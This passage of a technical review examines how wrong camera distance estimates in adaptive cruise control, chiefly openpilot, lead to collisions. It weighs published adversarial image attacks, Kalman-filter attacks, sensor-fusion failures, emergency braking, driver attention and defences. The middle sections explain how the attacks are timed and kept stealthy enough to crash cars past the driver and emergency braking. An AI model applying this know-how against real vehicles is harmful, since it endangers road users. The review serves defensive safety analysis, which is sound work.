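The braking distance depends on the square of the closing speed, so a modest speed error has a disproportionate effect. The effect of a distance error also depends on how the software obtains the speed. Suppose every distance estimate is 20% too long. If the software computes the closing speed from those estimates, the speed is also 20% too high, TTC is still correct, and braking starts slightly early, at 21 m. If the speed comes from another source and is correct, the same distance error delays braking until 15 m.

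The 15 m overestimate delays braking by 1.3 seconds, which is the error divided by the closing speed. If the lead vehicle is stationary, the closing speed is 26.8 m/s and the delay is only 0.6 seconds. Braking then starts at 88 m instead of 103 m, and the car needs to decelerate at 4.1 m/s² to avoid a collision. That is more than the ACC system may use, but a driver or AEB can easily brake that hard. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 50 mph, braking should start at 3 m. The estimate never falls that low, so the car doesn't brake at all, but it hits the lead vehicle at a relative speed of only 4.5 m/s.

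Real ACC systems normally start much earlier, because they aim for a following gap. Under Seyffarth's rule, with a standstill distance of 4 m and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the target gap at 35 mph is about 27 m. With a constant 15 m overestimate, the car settles about 12 m behind the vehicle in front, which is uncomfortably close but not a collision. If traffic slows below about 7 m/s (26 km/h), the target gap is shorter than 15 m, so a car that keeps to the rule hits the vehicle in front before its estimated gap reaches the target.

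### Errors that persist, flicker or point sideways

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) compared several types of error in simulation. Their vehicle used lidar, but they inserted the errors after the perception stage, so the results depend more on the controllers than on the sensor. The ACC and AEB controllers both followed simple rules. They report no collisions in 720 runs without inserted errors, 120 for each scenario.

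Losing track of the lead vehicle was the most dangerous error. When this lasted more than 0.4 seconds in motorway traffic, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and reassessed the hazard from the start, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. Overestimating the distance by 20% delayed braking by 0.5 seconds, and the minimum time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs. Underestimating the distance increased the frequency of emergency braking by 46.2% and reduced the average speed in stop-and-go traffic by 8.1%.

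Brief errors were harmless in the worked case, but they can matter when they trigger an emergency stop. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of the motorway runs, and in most of those runs the phantom had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections flickered from frame to frame, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs. Ganiuly and colleagues conclude that consistency over time affects safety more than the size of the spatial error.

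That conclusion is plausible, but the paper's exact percentages deserve little weight because it does not name the simulator and some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. AEB was supposed to act only when TTC fell below 1.2 seconds, and the lowest TTC in any baseline run was 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of those runs.

Small errors can also add up if they persist. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) simulated an attack on the ego vehicle's own speed reading rather than on its camera. The false readings rose gradually, and a Kalman filter did not remove the bias because such filters assume that errors average out over time. The gap to the vehicle ahead first widened, then collapsed to almost zero.

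Even an error of half a metre can be enough if it is sideways. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied cars that share their sensor data, one of which sent false data. The false data could shift another vehicle's apparent position by at most 0.5 m. In one test, a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appeared to be just outside it. The car behind braked late in 4 of 10 cases, with time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the opposite test, where a vehicle outside the lane appeared to be in it, the car behind braked needlessly on 9 of 12 simulated roads. An error of 0.5 m along the road would hardly have mattered, but the sideways error changed whether the car behind detected a vehicle in its lane.

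### An attack that waits for the right moment

Zhou and colleagues built these considerations into an attack on openpilot. Their attacker has access to the camera images and full knowledge of how the software works.

They first worked out when a wrong command is dangerous. For an acceleration command, they distinguish four situations:

| Time headway | Closing speed | Does accelerating create a hazard? |
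|---|---|---|
| Above the safe limit | zero or negative | No |
| Above the safe limit | positive | No |
| At or below the safe limit | zero or negative | No |
| At or below the safe limit | positive | Yes |

The suggested safe limit is a headway of 2 to 3 seconds, or 54 to 80 m at 60 mph. The attack stays inactive until the headway is short and the gap is closing. The table does not depend on the particular network, so the same timing rule would apply to any ACC system with the same function.

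The attack aims to make the estimated distance fall more slowly from frame to frame while keeping the change to the image small. Zhou and colleagues chose this over maximising the estimated distance because a sudden jump might reveal the attack. The image changes are confined to the area around the lead vehicle and stay within the range of noise that the software's filter is designed to handle. The computation must also keep up with the camera, which supplies a new image every 50 milliseconds.

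By slowing the fall in estimated distance, the attack makes the gap seem both larger and slower to close. This may help explain why the attack is so effective, since a constant error in the distance would often just make the car follow too closely.

The tests used openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA, with a simulated Honda Civic. The ego vehicle started 75 m behind the lead vehicle and travelled at 60 mph. In four scenarios, the lead vehicle drove at a steady 35 mph, drove at a steady 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph, or accelerated from 35 to 50 mph. Each method had 1,000 runs. Without AEB or a driver to intervene, the results were:

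| Method | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% |
| Standard gradient method, same timing rule | 53.4% |
| Full attack's image changes, random timing | 3.5% |
| Random pixel changes, same timing rule | 0.7% |

The result for random pixels matches the toy example in the previous section, where random changes mostly cancelled out. The gradient method did worse than the full attack mainly because it had time for only five steps per image, while the full attack carried its progress over from one image to the next.

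Zhou and colleagues take the 3.5% as evidence that timing is crucial. But the randomly timed attacks also lasted only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the full attack chose its own duration, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting at the wrong moment from the effect of stopping too soon. In the worked case, an error that delays braking by 1.3 seconds is disastrous if it covers the moment when braking is due, and a random two-second window in a 50-second run will usually miss that moment.

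The 100% result is also limited because the 1,000 runs repeat the same four scenarios on one simulated motorway. Additional tests add some variety. The attack succeeded in every run with four camera heights and three starting distances, and again in rain, under cloud and at sunset. In the weather and lighting tests, it shifted the lead vehicle's estimated position by 9.8 to 14.3 m.

### With emergency braking and a driver

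Zhou and colleagues then added AEB, the limits that openpilot's hardware places on commands, and a simulated driver. The driver brakes 2.5 seconds after noticing a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, speeding, a very short gap or a visible change in the displayed camera image. The driver notices each of these within a hundredth of a second.

The full attack still caused a collision in 82.6% of runs when AEB was off. That setting is realistic because installing openpilot disables AEB on some models. The rate was the same when AEB was on but received the same altered images as ACC. The rate fell to 48.7% when AEB used unaltered images from an independent camera. Random pixels and the gradient method caused no collisions in any of these settings.

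The gradient method's zero success rate depends on the assumption that drivers watch openpilot's screen. Its changes to the image alerted the simulated driver in every run, but a real driver would see them only on that screen, since the view through the windscreen is unaffected. The assumption also matters for the full attack. By default, the simulated driver reacts when the average change to the image exceeds 15%. The full attack's success rate stayed at 82.6% for thresholds above 1.5%, but fell to 20.4% at 1% and to zero at 0.5%.

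A small study of 30 people supports the claim that people would miss the changes. The participants sat in a parked car and watched recorded motorway drives on openpilot's screen. None said they would take over when the video contained either of the two faintest versions of the attack, while more than three-quarters noticed the random pixels. 80% said they would take control when shown a picture of the printed truck patch that Guo and colleagues had designed. The participants knew to look for something abnormal, so people on an ordinary drive would probably notice less.

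The 48.7% is harder to understand. In Zhou and colleagues' AEB model, full braking begins when TTC falls below the ego speed divided by 9.8 m/s². In the worked case that happens at a gap of 31 m, although 6.4 m would be enough, and partial braking begins earlier. With correct distances and brakes that respond at once, such a system should prevent the collision easily. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack changes the car's motion so gradually that AEB reacts too late. The formula alone doesn't support this explanation, so the result must also depend on something else in the simulation, perhaps slow brakes or errors in the AEB system's own estimates. They had checked the model in five scenarios, where it prevented every collision, but only at speeds up to 58 km/h. The success rate also counts every contact equally, from a light touch to a severe crash.

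Two other possible defences did not stop the attack. Combining the camera with a simulated radar reduced the error in the estimated distance but did not prevent the collisions. Zhou and colleagues also tried four simple image filters, but each either left the attack's success rate at 100% or made the car crash on unaltered images too.

### On a real car

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the work with a 2020 Lexus NX running the same version of openpilot. When they parked it 10 to 50 m behind another car, the attack shifted the estimated distance by 16.2 m on average. They then drove the four scenarios while running two copies of the network, one on the original images and one on the altered ones. The two copies' estimates differed by 15.3 m on average. In the simulator, shifts of more than 10 m had led to sudden acceleration and collisions.

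Recorded drives on a Californian motorway show how the shift varies with distance:

| True distance | Average shift in the estimate |
|---|---|
| under 20 m | 18.7 m |
| 20 to 40 m | 16.2 m |
| 40 to 60 m | 14.5 m |
| 60 to 80 m | 8.7 m |
| over 80 m | 3.7 m |

"True distance" here means the network's own estimate for the unaltered image. The shift averaged only 4.9 m over all distances, but it grew as the gap shrank and was largest at close range, where it does the most harm. If a car closes from 70 m to 10 m, the average shifts at those distances would make the estimate fall from about 79 m to 29 m, a drop of 50 m instead of 60 m. A closing speed computed from those estimates would be about a sixth too low.

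To test the complete system without risking a second car, the researchers built a mock one from plastic pipe and attached a photograph of a car's rear. Two remote-controlled robots moved it. The Lexus approached from 50 m with its cruise speed set to 28 mph (45 km/h). It detected the mock car and followed at about 5 mph when there was no attack, but under attack it kept going and hit the mock car, even though its emergency braking system was active. The collision came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the warning.

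Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a real crash, and it shows that the altered estimates can control a real car's speed. It is weaker evidence about emergency braking, because the Lexus's own system may have had trouble detecting an obstacle made of plastic pipe, which reflects radar much less than a metal car does. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the test.

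### Why not command the car directly?

An attacker who can alter the camera images may have simpler ways to cause a crash. If the attacker can also command the car to accelerate, the distance network's weakness hardly matters.

Zhou and colleagues tested this alternative. One version sent acceleration commands chosen to avoid raising an alarm. Another copied the exact commands that the camera attack had produced in earlier runs.

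| Attack | AEB off | AEB receives correct images | AEB receives altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered camera images | 82.6% | 48.7% | 82.6% |
| Commands within alarm limits | 81.9% | 20.3% | does not apply |
| Commands copied from the camera attack | – | 34.5% | does not apply |

The paper compares 82.6% for the camera attack with 20.3% or 34.5% for the direct commands. AEB shared the ACC camera in those runs, but attacks on the commands leave the images untouched, so AEB still had correct information. It is fairer to compare the direct commands with the camera attack's 48.7%, where AEB also saw the true distance. The camera attack still has some advantage, and it's unclear why, since the copied commands should have moved the car in the same way.

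The reply therefore works best for cars whose ACC and AEB depend on the same camera, because a single altered image defeats both functions, which false commands cannot do. With AEB off, false commands are as effective as altered images, and the objection stands. Zhou and colleagues add that false commands change the car's speed more noticeably and that some cars encrypt their command messages.

They also tried replacing the live images with recorded video. Even a clip chosen to match the road almost perfectly caused a collision in only 95.1% of runs, and there were no collisions when the simulated driver braked 2.5 seconds after the switch.

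### How far the result carries

Every success rate above is for an attacker with write access to the camera images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a display or projector could produce a similar effect from outside the car, but they didn't test one. Their numbers therefore don't apply to printed patches, which can't adapt to each frame.

The attacked version of openpilot was already old when the paper appeared in August 2025. The release notes for the next version, *commaai/openpilot v0.8.10*, mention a training fix that made lead-vehicle predictions "significantly more accurate", so the attacked network had a known fault in the output the attack targeted. The fix may or may not have made the network harder to attack, because better accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee resistance to altered ones. The end-to-end policy in the much later *openpilot 0.11* mostly ignores the lead-vehicle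 output, so an attacker would need a different objective. Zhou and colleagues argue that their approach should carry over to other ACC systems based on neural networks, but they tested only openpilot.

Because the simulated driver's reaction time is fixed, the simulation can overstate or understate the risk of a collision. At a closing speed of 11.2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 28 m in 2.5 seconds. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds has 11 m more, enough in the worked case to stop short of the lead vehicle instead of hitting it. A driver looking at a phone may not react at all, and in the two fatal Ford crashes neither driver braked. Zhou and colleagues list the driver model's fixed thresholds as a limitation, and also note that their simulation may have left out safety checks found in real cars.

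## Do emergency braking, radar and the driver prevent the collision?

When ACC gets the distance to the vehicle ahead wrong, automatic emergency braking (AEB), radar or the driver may still prevent a collision. Each can help only if it has better information than ACC had. An AEB system that uses the same camera's distance estimate has the same error, and a correct radar reading doesn't help if the software discards it. The driver sees the road directly but may have stopped watching because the system usually works.

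### Emergency braking with a wrong distance

AEB normally acts when TTC falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues use a version with a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, followed by three stages of braking:

| Response | Starts when TTC falls below |
|---|---|
| Warning | the driver's reaction time, plus the time the driver needs to brake to a stop |
| 90% braking | ego speed ÷ 3.8 m/s² |
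| 95% braking | ego speed ÷ 5.8 m/s² |
| Full braking | ego speed ÷ 9.8 m/s² |

Each braking threshold is the time the ego vehicle would need to stop completely at that deceleration. This leaves a wide margin when the lead vehicle is moving, because the ego vehicle then only has to slow to the lead vehicle's speed.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) with a closing speed of 20 mph (8.9 m/s). If the estimated distance is 15 m too long and the speed estimate is correct, the calculated TTC is 15/8.9 = 1.7 seconds too long, so every stage starts 1.7 seconds late:

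| Stage | Should start at | Actually starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% braking | 5.9 s (53 m) | 4.2 s (38 m) |
| 95% braking | 3.9 s (34 m) | 2.2 s (19 m) |
| Full braking | 2.3 s (20 m) | 0.6 s (5 m) |

If full braking were the only stage, the car would avoid the collision by about a metre, and a 0.15-second brake delay would use up that margin. With all three stages, a constant 15 m error is harmless here, because hard braking starts at 38 m.

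An AEB system that acts later is much more vulnerable. Ganiuly and colleagues simulated one that waited until TTC fell below 1.2 seconds. With the 15 m error, the calculated TTC is still 1.7 seconds at the moment of impact, so this system would never brake. Any constant overestimate larger than the TTC threshold multiplied by the closing speed disables a braking stage.

Thresholds that trigger braking earlier tolerate larger errors but cause more unnecessary braking. Few drivers would accept 90% braking at 53 m behind a car that is only 20 mph slower, and the traffic behind might not be able to stop.

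Braking too late to avoid a collision can still save lives. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at 1 g when it was 45 m away. In the crash data it cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. Simulations that only count collisions don't measure this benefit.

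### The safeguards in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested AEB and a simulated driver with openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. The ego vehicle travelled at 50 mph and approached slower traffic from 60 or 230 m away. There were six scenarios:

- The lead vehicle drives at a steady 30 mph.
- It accelerates from 30 to 40 mph.
- It slows from 40 to 30 mph.
- It brakes suddenly to a stop.
- Another vehicle cuts in.
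- The lead vehicle changes lanes and reveals a second vehicle ahead.

The distance error added to the network's output was 10 m when the lead vehicle was within 80 m, 15 m within 25 m and 38 m within 20 m. Other runs had a steering error, alone or together with the distance error. Each type of error was tested in 120 runs per setting.

Openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any added error. Ten of these crashes happened in the scenario where the lead vehicle braked to a stop. When the distance error was added and no safeguards were active, every run ended in an accident. The car hit the vehicle ahead in 82.5% of runs, and in the rest it left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside. At a range of around 2 m, the camera network stopped detecting the lead vehicle and the car accelerated.

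The safeguards had very different success rates against the distance error:

| Active safeguards | Runs without an accident |
|---|---|
| AEB using the wrong distance | 19.2% |
| Learned controller using correct data | 32.5% |
| Driver | 40.0% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45.0% |
| Driver, limits on commands and AEB using the wrong distance | 50.8% |
| AEB using the correct distance, with or without the others | 100% |

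The same AEB logic prevented every accident when it received correct data, but fewer than a fifth when it received the wrong distance. The 38 m error probably explains much of this. A lead vehicle 20 m away appears to be 58 m away. If it is travelling at 30 mph, even the first braking stage starts only if the closing speed is above about 7 m/s. A car that ACC has already slowed somewhat can therefore hit the lead vehicle without any emergency braking.

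The 100% figure is a best case, because the AEB system always had the true distance and never had to determine whether an object was real. It also braked very readily. In the cut-in scenario without added errors, the lowest TTC was 2.3 seconds, which would trigger 90% braking at any speed above about 32 km/h. Zhou and colleagues used similar thresholds in a different simulator, and their attack still caused collisions in almost half of the runs in which the AEB system received correct images.

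The simulated driver worked much like the one Zhou and colleagues used, normally braking 2.5 seconds after a sign of danger, but also reacted to vehicles cutting in. (The published figures for the driver alone add up to only 92%. The likely cause is a misprint in the collision rate, since 59.17% instead of 51.17% would complete the total and equal exactly 71 of 120 runs.)

Faster reactions helped only up to a point. The driver prevented 53 to 55% of accidents with a reaction time of 1 to 2 seconds, and 40 to 43% with 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. When the driver was the only safeguard, the driver braked in 66% of runs, so in many runs nothing prompted the driver in time. When AEB used the correct distance, the driver braked in 93% of runs, presumably because the collision warning was then correct too.

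Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues combined the distance and steering errors, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver, command limits and AEB together prevented only 50 to 52%. The driver and command limits without AEB prevented only 38%, so the drop came with the command limits, and adding AEB improved the result. The paper instead attributes the drop to AEB overriding the driver, and doesn't explain why prevention fell with the command limits.

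The learned controller was a small neural network that calculated throttle and steering from the last 0.2 seconds of correct sensor data. It took over when its commands differed from openpilot's by too much for too long. It cut forward collisions to 1.7% of runs, but in 65.8% the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside. AEB did far better with equally correct data. Chen and colleagues intended the network only as a basic comparison, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better one could do.

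### When the software discards a correct radar reading

Radar detects objects using reflected radio waves, so altering the camera image doesn't change its readings. But the software that combines radar and camera data determines whether those readings affect the car's speed.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, examined how openpilot 0.8.5 combined camera and radar. At very low speed, with a vehicle close ahead, it used the nearest radar object. Otherwise it followed these rules:

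1. If the camera network's confidence that there is a lead vehicle is 50% or less, assume the road ahead is empty.
2. If the confidence is higher, look for a radar object that matches the camera's estimate.
3. Use the radar reading if there is a match, and the camera's estimate if there isn't.

Under these rules, radar can correct a small camera error but may not correct a large one. If the camera's estimate is far enough from the true distance, the correct radar reading no longer matches it, and the software uses the camera's estimate instead.

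In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 m ahead of the car. The radar measured 3.9 m, but the camera network's confidence was only 13.5%, so the software reported no vehicle and the car hit the cyclist. In another crash, the confidence was 49.9%. In a third, the camera overestimated the distance to the lead vehicle, and the radar object that best matched this estimate was a truck in the next lane.

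Zhong and colleagues found more than 150 crashes of this kind in CARLA without an attacker. They replayed each candidate crash with an idealised rule that always chose the more accurate sensor, and counted only those the rule prevented. A search algorithm looked for scenarios likely to cause such crashes, so the total does not measure how often they would happen on the road.

### Why averaging can keep the error

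A Kalman filter combines the readings instead of choosing one. It predicts the current distance from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

For a single distance measurement, K is a number between 0 and 1. It is smaller when the designers expect the sensor to be noisy. If a camera and a radar measure the same distance with assumed typical errors σ_c and σ_r, the camera's share of their weighted average is

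σ_r² / (σ_c² + σ_r²)

If the designers assume equal errors for the camera and the radar, a camera reading that is 15 m too long makes the average 7.5 m too long. If they assume 2 m for the camera and 0.5 m for the radar, the average is only 0.9 m too long. But the standard filter does not give the camera less weight when its readings suddenly become much worse. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, note that the filter's uncertainty can be calculated in advance, without any measurements.

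In Zhong and colleagues' tests, fusion caused fewer distinct crashes with a Kalman filter (52) than with openpilot's rules (130). Some of the 52 occurred because the method ignored vehicles outside the ego vehicle's lane, even when they were about to cut in. A modified version that also considered vehicles moving towards the lane prevented 27 of the 52.

Ma and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit a Kalman filter by changing only the camera's measurements. In their main scenario, the ego vehicle travelled at 27 m/s towards a vehicle travelling at 17 m/s. The system was supposed to show a red warning when the gap fell below

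1.2v + v²/(0.8g)

where v is the closing speed and g is 9.8 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this distance is about 25 m. The simulated driver braked 1.2 seconds after the warning, when the gap was 14.6 m. Avoiding the collision took 12.8 m.

The attack delayed the warning by half a second, so the driver started braking at 9.6 m and could no longer avoid the collision. The radar data were correct throughout. In a second scenario, the attack triggered a false warning, and the driver's needless braking led to a collision with the car behind.

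This shows that correct radar data don't necessarily cancel a camera error. However, to control the warning for the full half-second, Ma and colleagues had to allow changes of up to 18 m in the camera's distance readings and 18 m/s in its speed readings. The attack failed with a limit of 14. Changes that large differ so much from the radar data that a simple comparison of the two sensors could reveal them. The attacker also knew the filter's settings and altered the measurements directly instead of the images.

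The collision depends on the driver braking at only 0.4 g. At 0.7 g, the driver would need about 7.3 m to avoid it and would still have 9.6 m.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar?

Supporters of camera-only systems can argue that a second sensor creates disagreements without showing which sensor is right. Zhong and colleagues support fusion but acknowledge this problem, and add that radar's low resolution can make it miss small moving objects. Always trusting the radar would not work well either, because the nearest radar object may be in the next lane, and the car might then stay behind a slow vehicle that it could safely pass. Seyffarth argued for a camera-only system mainly because of cost.

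Radar also has trouble with stationary objects. According to the NTSB, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar detects a stationary vehicle, because of the risk of false detections. Radar may therefore not prevent a collision if the camera misses a stopped car. In Philadelphia, for example, the Ford did not brake for what was probably a radar-only detection.

Radar often works when a camera doesn't, for example in darkness, according to Zhong and colleagues. The NTSB says radar's main advantage is that it can detect the speed of a moving object. Speed is what a camera has the most difficulty estimating. Ford's collision warning could respond to a moving object detected only by radar, even though AEB could not.

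The crashes Zhong and colleagues studied also weaken the argument about disagreeing sensors. In every crash they attributed to fusion, choosing the more accurate of the available readings would have prevented the collision. That is a reason to improve the fusion software. Removing the radar would have left the car with the worse reading in the crashes where the camera was wrong. Removing radar may not reduce false alarms either, since phantom braking may be linked to Tesla's switch to cameras alone.

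For ACC's usual task of following a moving vehicle, the case for radar is the stronger one, especially at night. It is much weaker when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at motorway speed, as in both fatal Ford crashes.

### Is the driver watching?

Altering a camera's image may affect AEB and fusion software, but it doesn't change what the driver sees through the windscreen. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford saw the stopped Honda and changed lanes in time, but the Ford's distracted driver did not react.

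Using the system can make drivers less attentive. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. The effect was stronger than with ACC alone. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial of the same system with 29 people. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. One of the three groups was already highly distracted in the first two weeks.

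Attention reminders help less than drivers' response times suggest. In an IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot, 14 people drove more than 19,300 km and received 3,858 attention-related warnings, or about one every 5 km. According to Malay Mail (2024), they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. This measures how long they took to satisfy a reminder, not how quickly they would notice a hazard and brake. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many learned the timing of the reminders, and some used that knowledge to continue distracting activities.

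These samples are small, and newer systems may monitor drivers better. But IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many systems didn't adequately check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take over. Many also worked when other important safety features were switched off. The Fords in the two fatal crashes, for example, let drivers use BlueCruise with AEB off. ArcaMax reports that Ford now requires AEB to be on for BlueCruise version 1.4 or later.

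The same Fords warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for about 5 seconds, and the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road restarted the timer. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 m in 5 seconds. In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking ahead when she was probably looking at her phone.

Drivers may also be less willing to intervene if this switches the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests this as one explanation for differences it found in a survey of 1,260 owners. But the survey compared how systems respond to steering, so the result may not apply to braking.

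Even drivers in manual control react more slowly after looking away. The NTSB describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds before a possible collision. After glancing inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glancing for longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and had more collisions. People also miss hazards they don't expect. In another experiment the NTSB cites, only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw each scene briefly missed 57% of the hazards. A driver whose ACC almost always brakes correctly may be similarly unprepared when it doesn't.

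An attentive driver still has to decide when to stop waiting for the car to brake. In the 20 mph closing-speed example, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² must notice the problem while the gap is at least 28 m. That gap is normal for openpilot, whose average following distances were 24 to 30 m in Chen and colleagues' runs without added errors, so only the speed difference looks wrong. ACC could still avoid the collision by braking at its 3.5 m/s² limit from as little as 11 m. When the driver has to start reacting, they therefore can't tell whether ACC will brake late or not at all.

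## Can the network be trained or filtered to resist these failures?

Emergency braking, radar and an attentive driver can help only after the network has produced a wrong distance. Engineers can try to prevent the error by training the network differently or by cleaning each image before the network processes it. Adversarial training and input filtering target deliberate attacks, while broader training data targets unfamiliar scenes. Image restoration could in principle help with both, because it is meant to make any input look like an ordinary image.

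### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, engineers attack the network while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The objective is

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(D_θ(x + δ), d) ]

Here x is a training image, d the true distance, δ a change to the image and ε the limit on its size. D_θ is the distance estimate of a network with settings θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximisation searches for the change within the limit that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the settings so that even this change has little effect. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a few gradient steps per image. These extra steps make training several times slower.

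Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, trained the depth networks Monodepth2 and DepthHints to resist attacks. Their training attack could change up to a tenth of an object's pixels by any amount, so it resembled a printed patch more closely than faint noise would. They pasted the attacked object, a car, into pairs of KITTI street images at 5 to 10 m. The method needs no measured distances, because the software uses the estimated depth map to reconstruct one image of a pair from the other, and errors in the map distort the result.

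They then designed new attacks against each hardened network, with the object 5 to 30 m away. The results for Monodepth2 were:

| Attack on the object's pixels | Error, original network | Error, hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a tenth of them | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Any change to a third of them | 9.99 m | 0.52 m |
| All of them, by up to 10% of the brightness range | 11.68 m | 1.53 m |
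| All of them, by up to 20% of the brightness range | 17.10 m | 3.46 m |

These errors are relative to each network's own estimate for the unaltered scene. Fine-tuning raised the mean error on normal KITTI images only slightly, from 2.13 to 2.16 m. Training from scratch gave more protection but raised that error to 2.47 m.

The protection depends on the examples used in training. A network trained on faint changes to every pixel still had an error of 4.32 m when the attack could change a third of the pixels freely. Training on patch-like changes generalised better, giving almost as much protection against faint changes of up to 10% as training on faint changes did. For a white saloon that was not in the training set, the error fell only from 4.26 m to 1.41 m.

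### Filtering and repairing the image

Input filters are meant to remove the attacker's changes and keep the features the network needs. Compression discards fine variations in brightness, median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction rounds the colours to fewer levels.

Rounding pixel values may not help. In the toy example from the section on pixel changes, changing each of 150,528 pixel values by 2 levels added 6 m to the estimate. If a filter rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 8, about three-quarters of the changes disappear, but the other quarter push a value over a rounding boundary and become changes of 8 levels. The average change is still 2 levels, so the estimate still shifts by about 6 m. Blurring removes a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but an attacker can choose a coarser pattern.

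Restoration uses a generative model, usually a diffusion model trained to remove noise step by step until an image resembles its training images. DiffPIR alternates between removing noise and adjusting the result to match the input image more closely. For ACC, the risk is that the restored image can look plausible but be inaccurate. If the model redraws the tyres of a car 90 m away one pixel too high, the distance estimate will be off by about 10 m, based on the geometry in the first section.

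### What the defences did for openpilot

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested these defences on openpilot's Supercombo network, using recorded drives from the comma2k19 dataset. They altered the area around the lead vehicle and compared each estimate with the network's estimate for the unaltered frame. Besides random noise, they used the fast gradient sign method, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and CAP-Attack, the method that Zhou and colleagues designed for openpilot. Without a defence, the average errors in metres were:

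| Distance to the lead vehicle | Random noise | Fast gradient sign method | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 0.30 | 18.34 | 34.45 | 29.62 |
| 20–40 m | 0.01 | 4.25 | 8.43 | 6.73 |
| 40–60 m | 0.03 | 3.92 | 8.11 | 6.42 |
| 60–80 m | 0.14 | 4.65 | 8.49 | 6.83 |

A positive error means that the estimate is too long. The defences changed the errors under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack, as follows:

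| Defence against Auto-PGD | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Diffusion restoration | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

Reducing the colour levels did not help at close range. Under the fast gradient sign method, it raised the error from 18.34 to 19.47 m, much as the toy example suggests. According to the paper's discussion, median blurring cut the errors from the fast gradient sign method and Auto-PGD by more than 10 m, but the measured reductions at distances below 20 m were 0.7 and 8.9 m.

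The study gives no distance errors for defended networks on clean images. The nearest substitute is the result with random noise, which barely affected the undefended network:

| Defence, with random noise only | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blurring | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.89 | −1.89 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 4.51 | −0.21 | −11.44 | −24.18 |
| Fewer colour levels | 1.66 | −0.53 | −2.33 | −2.57 |
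| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −43.04 |
| Diffusion restoration | −1.06 | −1.33 | −4.32 | −5.27 |

Randomisation gives almost the same errors with and without an attack, so it cancels most of the attack's effect. However, it makes a car 70 m away appear about 46 m away. This error is expected, because resizing and padding change the car's apparent size and position, the two main cues to its distance.

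The −43 m figure for adversarial training is harder to explain. The same network was wrong by only 0.2 to 1.5 m at that range under the three stronger attacks, and by almost nothing at 40 to 60 m. Chen and colleagues take the figure as a sign that training against close-range attacks damages long-range estimates, but a misprint or a few odd frames seems at least as likely. If the figure is correct, the car could brake hard for traffic that is still far away.

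These figures are all averages of signed errors, so the typical error in a single frame may be larger. Also, no controller acted on the estimates. In the worked case with a closing speed of 11.2 m/s, a constant 5.84 m overestimate would delay braking until the gap was 12 m. The car would then have to brake at 5.2 m/s², which is more than openpilot allows but well within what AEB or a driver can do.

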